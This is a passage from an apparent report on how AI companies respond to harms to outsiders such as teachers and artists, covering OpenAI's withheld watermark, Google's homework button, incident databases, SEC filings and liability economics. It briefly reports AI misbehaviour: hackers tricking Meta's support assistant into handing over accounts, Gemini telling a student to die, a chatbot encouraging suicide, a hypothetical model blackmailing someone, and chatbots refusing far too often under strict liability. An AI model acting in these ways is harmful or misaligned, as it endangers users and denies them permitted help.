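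The mark survives light editing. If a student rewrites the last third of the 400-word essay by hand, it will still have around 240 green words, a count that chance would produce only about once in 25,000 essays. Rewording the whole essay with another company's chatbot removes the mark, because the second program doesn't have the key and the share of green words falls back to about half. Search Engine Journal and Tom's Hardware reported this weakness in OpenAI's tool. A student can reword an essay this way in a minute, though many who are short of time might not bother.

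### Why OpenAI held the watermark back

By August 2024, OpenAI's staff had argued about the watermark for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the Wall Street Journal, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduced.

OpenAI surveyed people about AI detection in April 2023, according to a newspaper report quoted by Willison (2024) in *4th August 2024*. People worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a competitor didn't.

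The profit rule, with the extra term from the flattery case, predicts that OpenAI would keep the tool to itself, which it did. The fix would have cost almost nothing because the tool already existed, but R, the business lost from users who preferred unmarked text, could have been large. L was probably small, since most people who supported detection had no reason to stop using ChatGPT if OpenAI withheld the tool.

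The evidence about motive is also unusually direct. OpenAI had measured how its users were likely to react, and the Wall Street Journal reported that its employees "wavered" between the company's commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users.

However, the survey doesn't show how much business was at stake. BGR wrote that about a third of users would stop using the chatbot, but those users had said only that they would use it less. Total use would fall by 3% if 30% of users each cut their use by a tenth, and by 15% if they each cut it by half. People also often fail to change their habits after saying they will.

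Many of the users who objected may have been honest people who feared being falsely accused, since 69% of those surveyed expected false accusations. Outsiders could also be harmed either way, because teachers could lose time and students could be falsely accused.

Another reason OpenAI gave was that the tool could disproportionately affect groups such as non-native English speakers. The detector shouldn't flag sentences these students wrote themselves, because the test depends on the watermark's key, not on fluency. But a student who writes an essay in imperfect English and asks ChatGPT to correct it may hand in watermarked text, and the detector can't distinguish that student from one who wrote nothing. Native speakers need such corrections less, so the tool would flag them less often. The concern is reasonable, although a school could address part of it by allowing students to use ChatGPT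 for corrections.

Willison thought the decisive problem was competition. With several good chatbots available, a determined cheat can choose one without a watermark, so a company that adds a watermark loses users and doesn't stop the cheating. This makes the case a weaker example of outsiders losing to customers, since the outsiders might not have gained much, although a watermark would still have caught students who didn't switch. The survey question also assumed that a competitor had no watermark, so a law requiring every developer to mark its text could remove much of the commercial objection, though students could still reword the text to avoid detection.

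The case supports the view that customers' wishes can outweigh harm to outsiders, but OpenAI had other respectable reasons to hesitate. Its decision would look worse if the watermark had been hard to remove.

### Guessing from style

OpenAI had already released a detection tool in early 2023, a classifier for AI-written text that did not need a watermark. It detected 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to Information Age.

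If a teacher had 100 essays and 30 were AI-written, a tool with those error rates would flag about eight of the 30 and about six of the other 70. A flagged student would have a 45% chance of being innocent. Times Higher Education reported that OpenAI withdrew the classifier after about half a year because of its "low rate of accuracy".

Concern for its reputation may have pushed OpenAI in the right direction there, and also made it more cautious about the watermark. If a detector wrongly flags an honest student's work, reporters can name the student and the company. They have no such story when thousands of teachers each lose a few minutes because a company released no detector.

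Schools buy AI detectors from other companies, and the chatbot companies don't pay for them. Local News Matters (2025) found that the California State University system paid Turnitin more than $1.1 million in 2025, including an extra $163,000 for its AI detector.

Teachers in 2026 had limited faith in detection software. In the Ipsos poll, 4% found it very reliable, 32% somewhat reliable and 21% unreliable, while 42% had never used it. Nearly half of those who had used it said they didn't rely on it at all to decide whether work was a student's own. Still, 64% of all teachers polled wanted their school or district to provide it free, and 7% were against.

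Universities warn their staff not to treat a detector's report as proof. Utah State University's *AI in Teaching* advises teachers to check whether a flagged text is under 400 words or mixes several authors' writing, since either can produce a false result. The University of Nevada, Reno's *How can I detect unauthorized AI usage?* warns that detectors make more mistakes with non-native English speakers. Unlike errors in detecting a watermark, these mistakes come from the student's writing style, and they can harm students who never used a chatbot.

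Mandernach, who directs a teaching centre at Grand Canyon University, wrote that detection took hours and "rarely produced a usable outcome". She recommends talking to students about their work. These conversations probably give better evidence than a detector's score, but spending ten minutes with each of 120 students takes 20 hours.

### The homework button in Chrome

On 2 September 2025, Google quietly added a "homework help" button to its Chrome browser. When a student logged in to Chrome opened a course page in Canvas, a widely used system for coursework and quizzes, the label on the Google Lens image-search button changed to "Homework Help", according to Emory University's *What is Google’s “Homework Help”?* (2025). Two clicks could produce an answer to the question on the screen, even during a test.

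The Washington Post's *Teachers got mad about a cheat button in Chrome* (2025) reported that Emory, two campuses of the University of California and other universities had warned their teachers about the button. Several days after the newspaper contacted Google, the company said it had temporarily paused the button but didn't promise to keep it off. By 19 September, 17 days after the launch, the button had disappeared from Canvas pages.

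Teachers got a quick response about Google's homework help button, and they could trace the harm without the usual difficulty. The button was in Google's own browser, it looked the same to everyone, and anyone could take a screenshot of it. It was also easy to write headlines about, because it offered homework help during an exam.

Google gave up very little by removing the button. In a message that D2L passed on to its customers, Google had called the button a test of a shortcut to Lens, and it kept Lens itself. A Berkeley notice quoted in The Cheat Sheet's *Google's Cheat Button Is Not Gone After All* said that students could still open the same function by hand. Google had likewise removed the gorilla label from Google Photos and left the software running. Removing the button probably did some good, since several instructors had feared that students would take it for an official part of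 the course. The Washington Post found no public reports of anyone using it to cheat, but the school year had only just begun.

Many schools use Google's education accounts, so they were in one sense its customers, and their administrators could switch Lens off. That was little help to universities, where students mostly use their own computers. In its statement, Google mentioned what students valued before it mentioned working with educators. Google may have worried about its standing with schools, but the newspaper's questions alone could have been enough to make it act.

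### When schools pay the bill

Companies that sell mainly to schools took the teachers' side more clearly. Instructure, which makes Canvas, told The Washington Post that it didn't "support or condone" the button. D2L, which makes a competing system, welcomed the pause and said it shared the concerns about cheating and student data. Both companies would lose business if universities decided online quizzes were worthless, which gave them an unusual commercial reason to share the teachers' concern.

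AI developers have been more willing to help teachers use their products than to help them check essays. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, and several major AI developers are partners in a National Academy for AI Instruction, which held its first training session in New York in March 2026. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, according to *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?* (Vilcarino, 2026). Many teachers want AI training, but only 44% in the Ipsos poll said their school offered any. Training also benefits the developers, because teachers who learn to use AI may keep using it and recommend it to their schools. It can show teachers how to design better assignments, though someone still has to find time to redesign them.

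Schools are becoming more important as buyers. In the same poll, 44% of teachers said their school provided AI software for teachers, and 21% said it provided some for students. A developer could lose significant business if a large school district banned AI. Rubin reported in *Survey* in November 2026 that parent groups had pushed for bans in New York and Los Angeles, although 77% of parents in a national poll wanted schools to teach students to use AI effectively. The threat of a ban can push a company to improve the version it sells to schools, but it does less to improve the ordinary chatbot that students use at home.

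### Software that takes the quiz

With Google's button, a student still had to read the suggested answer and click on it. An AI agent that works inside a browser can in principle do both, so a student could have it complete a whole online quiz. This would not affect supervised exams, but online courses would lose one of the few forms of assessment they have.

Companies market these tools differently. Google described homework help as a way to "learn and understand things visually". The Washington Post also mentioned new AI browsers that their makers were promoting to young users, and a tool called Cluely for people who want to "cheat on everything". Teachers' anger is unlikely to hurt a product with that pitch, and may even work as advertising.

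For now, universities are buying software from other companies to guard against cheating with AI. The University of Missouri System's *Information and guidance on Chrome Homework Help* told teachers to use a locked-down browser for classroom quizzes, and warned that many companies were introducing AI tools. For online tests, it suggested either that browser or Honorlock, a monitoring service that flags attempts to use such tools and pauses the test. Honorlock also records the student's screen, so even students who don't intend to cheat lose some privacy.

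## What thousands of recorded AI incidents show

Tay, the blocked gorilla label and Google's homework button are well known partly because the companies reacted, so these few cases can't show how often companies fix a product that has harmed somebody. To study that, researchers use three public databases, which together hold records of about 9,000 AI incidents since 2016. Volunteers run the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Editors of the AI Incident Database review news reports that anyone can submit. The third database, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, groups news stories about AI harm into events.

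### How often the product changes

*What Comes After Harm?* covers 1,060 incidents that the AIAAIC Repository had received before December 2024. The researchers identified ten kinds of response in 200 of the incidents, then used a language model to look for each kind in every incident's summary and news articles. In a sample they checked by hand, the model was right about the responses 87% of the time. The table leaves out the tenth kind, public outcry, which the model found in 95 incidents.

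| What followed | Incidents | Share | Who most often acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators (220) |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| Penalty | 114 | 11% | Regulators (101) |
| Design change | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) |
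| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

One incident can count in several rows. Together, the removals, design changes and discontinuations would cover 11% of the incidents if they overlapped as much as possible, and 26%, or 280 incidents, if they never overlapped. So at least 780 incidents, or about 74%, led to no reported change in the product.

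Some of those incidents gave a company nothing obvious to fix, for example when a scammer cloned somebody's voice with unknown software. Others were too recent for their outcome to be known. Book authors sued Anthropic in 2024, so at the end of that year their case would have counted as a lawsuit without compensation, although a court has since approved $1.5 billion. The language model's mistakes also distort the counts of rare responses more than those of common ones. If it wrongly reported a discontinuation in 2% of the other incidents, about 20 of the 47 discontinuations it reported would be errors.

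A public statement is an easy standard to meet, because the 51% includes denials and excuses. It includes Tesla's release of vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault in a crash involving its driver-assistance system. Regulators imposed 101 of the 114 penalties, which is unsurprising because penalties usually come from outside the company. The compensation figure combines voluntary payments with settlements and court orders, so it doesn't measure how often fear of bad publicity alone led a company to pay.

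A larger study gives similar results. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues took 9,705 entries from all three databases, with one news article for each, and used a language model to extract every response the article reported. The model found no response in 29% of the articles. Among the entries with a response, 34% to 45%, depending on the database, mentioned action by courts, police or regulators, 20% to 25% mentioned a restriction on the product or its use, and 3% to 4% mentioned denial or avoidance.

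Those figures count reported actions and promises, and nobody checked whether the actions happened or helped. For example, Character.AI's announcement that it had hired more safety staff counts as a response, regardless of what the new staff achieved. Denial is probably more common than 4%, because a company that stays silent gives journalists little to report.

One incident that Popchanovska and colleagues describe allows a comparison between countries, which the Grok case did not. In 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, and Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI maintained that it complied with European privacy law, but it switched ChatGPT off in Italy, corrected several of the faults the authority had found and restored the service that spring. It left ChatGPT on in countries without such an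 order, so publicity alone can't explain the shutdown.

### Who gets an answer

*From Incidents to Insights* uses a much stricter definition of a response. Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tried to tag reports in which a company officially acknowledges an incident. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports about 48 of the database's 962 incidents. The researchers read these reports and found that only five met the definition. The five included Microsoft's apology for Tay, a report by the operator of a security robot that had hit a toddler in a shopping centre, and Google's admission that its Gemini chatbot drew inaccurate historical pictures. Most of the others recorded what a spokesperson had told a journalist, or what others such as parents and politicians had done about the incident.

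Different definitions explain much of the gap between the five official acknowledgements among 962 incidents and the public statements in 51% of incidents. The larger figure includes one-sentence replies from press offices to reporters.

The study also concludes that knowing who is responsible doesn't lead to better accountability, which would weaken the idea that tracing a harm to a company puts pressure on it. A single organisation had both built and run the system in 45% of all the incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. That is 16 incidents instead of the expected 22 or so, a gap that chance could easily produce. Many of the tagged responses also came from people outside the company, so they are a poor measure of how companies react.

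One of the incidents with the most responses shows where people turn when they can't identify a company. In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude pictures of their classmates. The database names neither the maker of the software nor the person who used it. Parents organised meetings and pressed the school to act, the police opened an investigation, and legislators took up the issue. The editors tagged 21 reports about it.

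The researchers also tentatively suggest that organisations harmed by AI get better responses than individuals do. Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month of one of its products harming an organisation, but the researchers count only a blog post as its response to its chatbot Tay. That comparison is a little unfair, because Microsoft also took Tay offline.

### What companies tell their investors

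Company filings offer evidence of which AI risks managers think matter enough to mention. Allmendinger and colleagues merged duplicates in the three databases, which left 9,001 incidents. Only 2,230 involved a company that reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in 1,901 of those, the company had filed reports both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and every passage about AI in 18,229 filings into the same 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results.

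In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of "harmful content" in its filings, so the study counts the incident as disclosed. That same month, changes to Google's search rankings cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not name that type of risk in any filing, before or after.

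The category of "social system harms", which filings rarely mentioned (2%, compared with 67% for system failures), is narrower than its name suggests. It contains 169 incidents of three types: damage to public information, disinformation and mass surveillance, and the concentration of power.

In these filings, companies disclose what is financially material, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. Supporters of this standard argue that harm to outsiders eventually reaches investors through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Under a broader standard, impact materiality, companies would also disclose harm that never costs them anything. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that harm to other people appears in the filings mainly when somebody can make the company pay for it. They want companies to report under both standards, or public authorities to impose costs for the harms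 the filings now omit.

A statistical check supports this finding. It shuffled the risk types at random among each company's incidents from the same year, to simulate companies disclosing risks without regard to the kind of harm. About 29% of social system harms would then have had a matching disclosure beforehand, compared with the actual 1%.

The 2% figure depends on how finely one divides the risks. With seven broad groups instead of 24 types, 42% of social system harms have a match. That seems too generous, because a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers then counts as a warning about damage to public information generally. The narrower types are probably the better choice, but the true figure is a matter of judgement, and 2% is at the strict end.

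A missing disclosure also doesn't prove that an incident cost the company nothing. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon named no AI harm in its filings before or after the accident, although injured workers cost an employer money. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. For companies that large, almost any single accident is too small to matter to investors.

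A disclosure also doesn't show that the company learned anything. Of the 972 times a company first named a type of AI risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made AI risk a standard topic. Only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. As these warnings spread, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Harm to social groups through discrimination or toxic content went from mostly undisclosed to almost always disclosed, so filings do cover some harms to outsiders. Harms to social systems remained almost completely absent from the filings.

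Many of the warnings are too general to be much use. In a sample of 94 incidents with a matching disclosure, 43 matched only a broad sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies rarely rewrite these passages after something goes wrong. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts. In a filing two weeks later, Meta changed a warning that its AI work "may introduce additional risks" to say that it had introduced them, but the passage didn't mention the stolen accounts.

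More specific disclosure might put more pressure on companies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study that found fewer injuries at US mines after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Investors can use injury records to compare mining companies, but they can't compare AI companies using a statement that AI "may" cause harm.

### Why the filings mention artists' work

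The risk type closest to artists' complaints is economic and cultural devaluation. It covers incidents in which AI devalues creative or skilled work, or somebody appropriates that work. Companies named this risk in their filings for at least 58% of such incidents, which puts it in the same range as security holes and unreliable software. If companies disclose only the risks that threaten them, artists' losses seem to be a substantial threat to them.

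The wording in the filings suggests a narrower explanation. Alphabet's list of AI risks includes "intellectual property infringement or misappropriation", and Allmendinger and colleagues count that phrase as disclosing devaluation. So a company that warns investors about copyright claims counts as disclosing harm to artists, even if it has written nothing about illustrators losing work. These warnings cover one of artists' three complaints, the use of their work without permission, but barely address imitation of style or lost commissions.

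In 50 devaluation incidents, the company had not disclosed the matching risk when the incident began. It had done so by its next filing in 17 of them (34%), compared with 9% across all types of risk. Lawsuits probably explain much of this difference. In February 2023, the company behind Snapchat named no AI harm in its annual filing. By October, it was warning about intellectual property rights in AI and mentioned "ongoing litigation against our peers".

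The timing fits, since artists and authors began suing AI companies in 2023, but companies were adding AI warnings of every kind then, so the timing can't settle the question. A comparison with employment harms helps a little. Those harms, which include job losses, had no matching disclosure in more than half of cases, compared with at most 42% for devaluation. A worker whose employer replaces her with software usually has no legal claim against the software's maker, whereas an artist may have one for copying. But the difference in disclosure is modest, and some of it may come from how incidents get into the databases. If an artist's complaint makes the news mainly when somebody sues, the recorded incidents are the ones most likely to cost a company money.

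These disclosures are therefore better evidence for F in the company's rule, the expected cost of fines and damages, than for L, the lost business. They show that companies take the threat of lawsuits from artists seriously, which companies could do even if customers didn't care whether an image generator had put an illustrator out of work.

### Share prices after AI incidents

Event studies, which measure unusual movements in a company's share price, might show whether investors expect an AI incident to drive customers away. There are few event studies of AI incidents so far, and the best-known result is hard to believe. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average short-term loss of 21.04% at companies that had an AI incident, which is ten times the corrected loss that de Batz and Kočenda estimated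 for financial crime.

The average comes from five companies. If one of them lost 85% of its value and the other four lost 5% each, the average would be 21%, although no company's loss would be close to that. Durongkadej and colleagues also report that companies with AI incidents had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others. The incidents may have caused those problems, but companies already in trouble may also have been more careless with AI, or their shares may have been falling for other reasons.

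Larger samples don't always solve the problem. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) covers cyber incidents at North American companies from 2012 to 2022, after which share prices fell by an average of about 0.89% over three days. Standard calculations made this fall look very unlikely to be chance, but they didn't account for the fact that similar companies' shares tend to move together and that prices swing more widely around big news. After adjusting for both, the researchers could no longer rule out chance for the average incident. Data breaches still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3%. One would expect reputation to matter there, because a breach exposes people's information, often that of the company's own customers.

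Event studies of AI incidents have the same problem, and they will often miss losses because the companies are so large. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings.

Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang reporting that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. That agrees with Brady's suggestion that pollution news moves prices less once investors expect it. This effect would also give companies a reason to list every imaginable AI risk in vague terms, as many now do. But companies that disclose more may differ in other ways. For example, they may be larger, and larger companies' shares would react less anyway.

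Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, studied how investors treat AI risk in general rather than particular incidents. If investors worry about a risk that affects many companies, they should demand a higher return on shares that are sensitive to news about it. Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles by type of AI risk and found reliable evidence of this higher return only for news about misinformation, and not for news about social and economic harm, including lost jobs.

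The peaks in the misinformation news came mostly from stories about AI laws and government orders, and Shen thinks investors were responding to uncertainty about policy. The social and economic category combined job losses with subjects such as data centres' energy use, which may push different companies' shares in opposite directions, so that the effects cancel out. These results therefore don't show that investors worry about misinformation but not about unemployment.

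### How staff use other companies' failures

People who work on AI safety inside companies can describe some of what share prices don't reflect. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 of them, from 13 companies, between July and September 2023. Ten were scientists or engineers, and the rest were managers or worked on products. Asked what had persuaded their companies to spend more on making AI fair and safe, all 16 mentioned fear of bad press.

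The bad press was often about another company. Six of them kept or valued a list of other companies' public failures to show to colleagues. One said that "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies". A few used the AI Incident Database for this. Another company's failure is persuasive because it shows that a firm was wrong to think it had its AI under control, and colleagues can learn from it without having a failure of their own.

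The databases record what happened to the product that failed, so their counts of fixes leave out repairs to other companies' products. If a bank reads about a competitor's biased lending software and quietly corrects its own, no entry will mention it. Apple's photo app, for example, seemed to copy Google's block on gorillas. Some incidents with no reported repair may therefore have led to repairs elsewhere, but nobody knows how often this happens.

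The interviews also suggest that publicity and legal pressure are harder to separate than the company's rule implies. One participant said that press coverage makes a lawsuit more likely, and that even a weak lawsuit can force a company to hand over embarrassing documents. If so, bad publicity raises F as well as L.

Fear of the press could also discourage good work. One participant's company was working on AI fairness but was too scared to talk about it or do anything visible, in case a journalist found the effort inadequate. Praise did little to offset this fear. The researchers found only one case where praise had motivated a company, after an ethics award. Chatbots had made more people aware of the risks, but in many companies enthusiasm for building such products grew faster than concern.

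Awareness varied by harm. A participant at a large manufacturer said that fairness and privacy got plenty of support but effects on labour were "a little murkier". This is one person's remark, but it is what we would expect if companies direct their budgets to the harms that make headlines.

The sixteen volunteers were recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, so they are not a representative sample. Because their job is to win support for AI safety, they may also remember the arguments that worked and forget the times managers ignored a frightening example. None of them mentioned collective action by employees, although thousands of Google's staff had protested against a military contract in 2018. Wang and colleagues can show that staff find bad publicity useful, but not how much it changed spending.

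### Harms that never become a story

Nearly all the incident figures come from news reports, so they cover harms that somebody has already made public. In the company's rule, q is 1 for every incident in the databases. The figures can show what happened after publicity, but not what difference the publicity made, because there is no matching set of unpublicised harms to compare them with.

Unrecorded harms and unrecorded repairs bias the results in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 faulty AI products harm people, 200 of them make the news, and companies fix 50 of those 200. The databases show a repair rate of 25% whatever happens to the other 800. If companies fix none of those, the true rate is 5%. If they find and quietly fix half of them, the true rate is 45%.

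The people who compile the records add biases of their own. Submissions to the AI Incident Database are almost exclusively in English, and a few contributors, many of them past or present editors, have each sent in hundreds of reports. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, one of them said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when they found nothing new or ran out of time. The database has seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and that number may partly reflect the interests of a small team of editors.

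The four studies of incidents also draw on the same three databases. Their agreement that companies respond weakly may therefore reflect bias in the shared data, and it is less convincing than if each study had collected its own cases.

Private companies are missing from the filings study as well. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company that reports to the SEC except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X also appear often, but Allmendinger and colleagues had no SEC filings to examine from any of these four companies. So the study leaves out several of the companies whose chatbots and image generators draw the most complaints from artists and teachers.

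The databases also tend to miss diffuse harm because they record events, such as a car crash with a date, a place and a victim. A teacher who spends 15 more minutes a week checking essays has no such event to report, and neither does an illustrator who gradually loses commissions over two years. These losses can enter a database if somebody sues or publishes a study, but then the entry describes the lawsuit or the study's headline finding and leaves out most of the victims. Surveys such as the Ipsos poll of teachers can find these people because they question those who might have been harmed, whether or not there has been a news story, though they seldom identify which company's product was responsible.

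## The argument for regulation and the objections to it

Economists made the case for regulating small, scattered losses long before AI existed. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Arthur Pigou gave the example of factory smoke in large towns, which damaged buildings and vegetables and made people spend more on laundry, cleaning and artificial light. The factory paid for none of this. Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm outsiders and subsidising those that help them.

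In the textbook version, the tax equals the harm. The bookkeeping company's mistaken payment demands cost 500,000 outsiders $10 each, but fixing the defect would cost the company $2 million and ignoring it only $240,000. A tax of $10 on each mistaken demand would add $5 million to the cost of ignoring the defect, so the company would fix it even if nobody complained. The government would need to count the demands and put a price on each, but it wouldn't need to know how to repair the software. Counting and pricing the harm is much harder when it is a lost commission or a doubtful essay.

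Another of Pigou's examples resembles the teachers' complaint. He agreed with the playwright Bernard Shaw that the alcohol trade's accounts should include the cost of the extra police and prisons it makes necessary. Police and prisons have to deal with crimes committed by the brewers' customers, much as schools have to deal with essays that students produce with chatbots.

### Coase and the cost of making a deal

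Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that Pigou's followers had misunderstood the problem. Stopping a factory from harming its neighbours harms the factory, so somebody has to compare the two harms. He also showed that the people involved might do this themselves, without a tax.

In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would earn the rancher $2 a year but destroy crops worth $3. If the law makes the rancher pay for the crops, he won't keep the steer, because he would lose $1 a year. If it doesn't, the farmer will pay up to $3 a year to be rid of the steer, and the rancher will accept anything over $2. The rancher gives up the steer in both cases, and the law affects only whether the farmer pays him to do so.

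Bargaining works when making a deal costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. An illustrator with 400 pictures in a training collection might be owed $200 for them, at 50 cents each. If finding the illustrator, confirming who owns the pictures and signing a contract takes $300 worth of time, there will be no deal, even if the illustrator would have accepted $100.

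Teachers also face a free-rider problem. A watermark in a chatbot's text would help every school, including those that paid nothing towards it. Together, teachers could afford to pay a chatbot company a great deal to mark its text, but as Olson's theory predicts, each would do better to let the others pay.

Coase accepted that regulation might improve matters when many people are affected, as with smoke. But he didn't think a market failure was enough to justify it, because officials make mistakes, come under political pressure, and apply general rules to cases they don't fit. Sometimes it is best to do nothing. His argument also raises an awkward question for teachers about whether schools can avoid the harm more easily than chatbot companies can. Perhaps they can when an essay is short enough for students to write easily in class, but an online school doesn't have that option.

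### Lawsuits or rules

A government that decides to act can make companies compensate their victims afterwards, which is liability, or tell them in advance what to do, which is regulation. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between them:

- whether the parties or the authorities know more about the activity and its risks
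- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether it would actually face a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

One reason to handle artists' claims through liability rather than regulation is that developers know what they trained on and artists know which pictures are theirs, while an official starts out knowing neither. Liability works less well when the developer can't pay. Anthropic could afford a $1.5 billion settlement, but a small company that had copied the same books would have gone bankrupt and paid the authors very little.

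A more serious problem is that victims may not sue. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) describes a precaution that costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent. If the harm is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues and the company doesn't take the precaution. One remedy is to raise damages for the victims who do sue. If a developer pays only one in 50 of the illustrators it harms, it would owe that illustrator 50 times the loss, or $10,000 instead of $200. US copyright law similarly sets minimum damages of $750 for each registered work, but illustrators rarely register everything they draw.

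The expense of lawsuits is another argument against liability. Shavell cites estimates that victims and companies spend a dollar or more on lawsuits for every dollar that victims receive. But they spend that money only after someone has been harmed, while a regulator costs money every year. For artists, then, liability can deal with the copying of registered work, especially when they can sue as a class, but regulation has more to offer people whose claims are small or whose work is unregistered.

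Teachers know how long it takes to check essays, and AI companies know how to mark their text as AI-generated. Detailed rules about assessment would probably go wrong, because officials know less about both and the best way to set an essay differs between history and nursing. A large AI company could afford a few hundred million dollars a year, so ability to pay is not an obstacle.

However, lawsuits would almost never happen. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, includes harm that is widely dispersed or hard to trace among the reasons that injurers escape being sued. The teachers' loss is both dispersed and hard to trace, and they have no obvious legal claim anyway. Proving in court which chatbot wrote an essay would cost far more than 15 minutes of a teacher's time is worth. A rule for a handful of large developers would be much cheaper,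 so both cost and the unlikelihood of lawsuits favour regulation.

### What lawyers propose for AI

Kolt applies the idea of an uncharged harm to AI and adds that some harms, such as the damage from a flaw in widely used software, may be too large for any company or insurer to compensate. He also notes that competition discourages caution, because a company that delays a product for safety reasons may fall behind one that doesn't. He wants regulators to try several unrelated strategies at once and to give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes. Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes makes sense for disasters, but it would do little for teachers and illustrators, whose losses are small, frequent and fairly predictable.

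The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, compares two kinds of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the courts expect. He mostly prefers negligence because AI benefits many people who don't pay for it. For example, a chatbot might answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer had to pay whenever somebody used an answer to hurt themselves, it would train the chatbot to refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answer wasn't justified.

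Negligence cases also produce publicity. The victim has to show what the company knew and how it made its decisions, so lawyers look for embarrassing documents. Adam Raine's parents, for example, alleged that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Ramakrishnan quotes a claim that such reputational harm deters companies more than the damages do. One of the studies cited for that claim, by Karpoff and Lott, is about fraud, where the victims were often customers or investors, so the claim may not hold when the victims are strangers to the company.

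He still thinks some victims should not have to search for evidence. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, he thinks a jury should be able to find the company negligent on that fact alone.

Negligence also works better than strict liability when a company might cause more harm than it could pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence it has some reason, because a jury might find that it had taken enough care by doing so.

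Under either kind of liability, a company that investigates its own product may find evidence that victims can use against it. The Anthropic case showed a similar problem with reputation, since the company that searched its records got the bad headlines. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments must require developers to investigate risks and must let independent experts check the work. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that such rules might be premature, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities were starting to appear.

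His proposals would do little for artists or teachers. The law he discusses deals mainly with physical injury, and he would extend it to financial and emotional losses only when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. That extension would cover a model that blackmails somebody but not one that writes a student's essay on request.

### Losing work to a cheaper competitor

The most serious objection to regulating on artists' behalf comes from the chapter in which Pigou argued for taxing smoke. When a new method makes something cheaper, the people who used the old method lose income. Some writers of his time wanted to count that loss as a cost to society, like the damage from smoke. Pigou called this a "somewhat specious fallacy", because buyers gain whatever sellers lose through a lower price.

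For example, a publisher would pay up to $700 for a book cover, and an illustrator charges $500 for one, using time that could earn $300 in other jobs. Each gains $200 from the deal. Then an image generator makes an equally good cover for $20, including the operator's time.

| | Illustrator makes the cover | Generator makes the cover | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher's gain | $200 | $680 | +$480 |
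| Illustrator's gain | $200 | $0 | −$200 |
| Total | $400 | $680 | +$280 |

The illustrator is worse off, but society gets the same cover for $20 and can use $300 worth of the illustrator's time for something else. The illustrator's loss is a pecuniary externality, a loss that reaches people only through changed prices or demand. A tax on the generator equal to that $200 loss would also fall on people who were never going to hire an illustrator. Someone willing to pay $50 for a picture of their dog would go without one, even though it would cost $20 to make and take no work from anyone.

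Pigou pointed out that if governments had counted such losses, railways would have had to compensate canals. Towns could have protected their trams by refusing to license buses, and some did delay electric lighting until their gas plant had worn out. He added that protecting old methods slows later inventions, because people improve a method by watching it in use.

The comparison behind this objection assumes that the $20 covers all the generator's real costs, and it leaves out risk. In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that pecuniary externalities can make an economy less efficient when people can't fully insure themselves, and no insurer sells illustrators a policy against technology that makes their careers obsolete. This could justify some kinds of intervention, but hardly a general rule against cheaper competitors.

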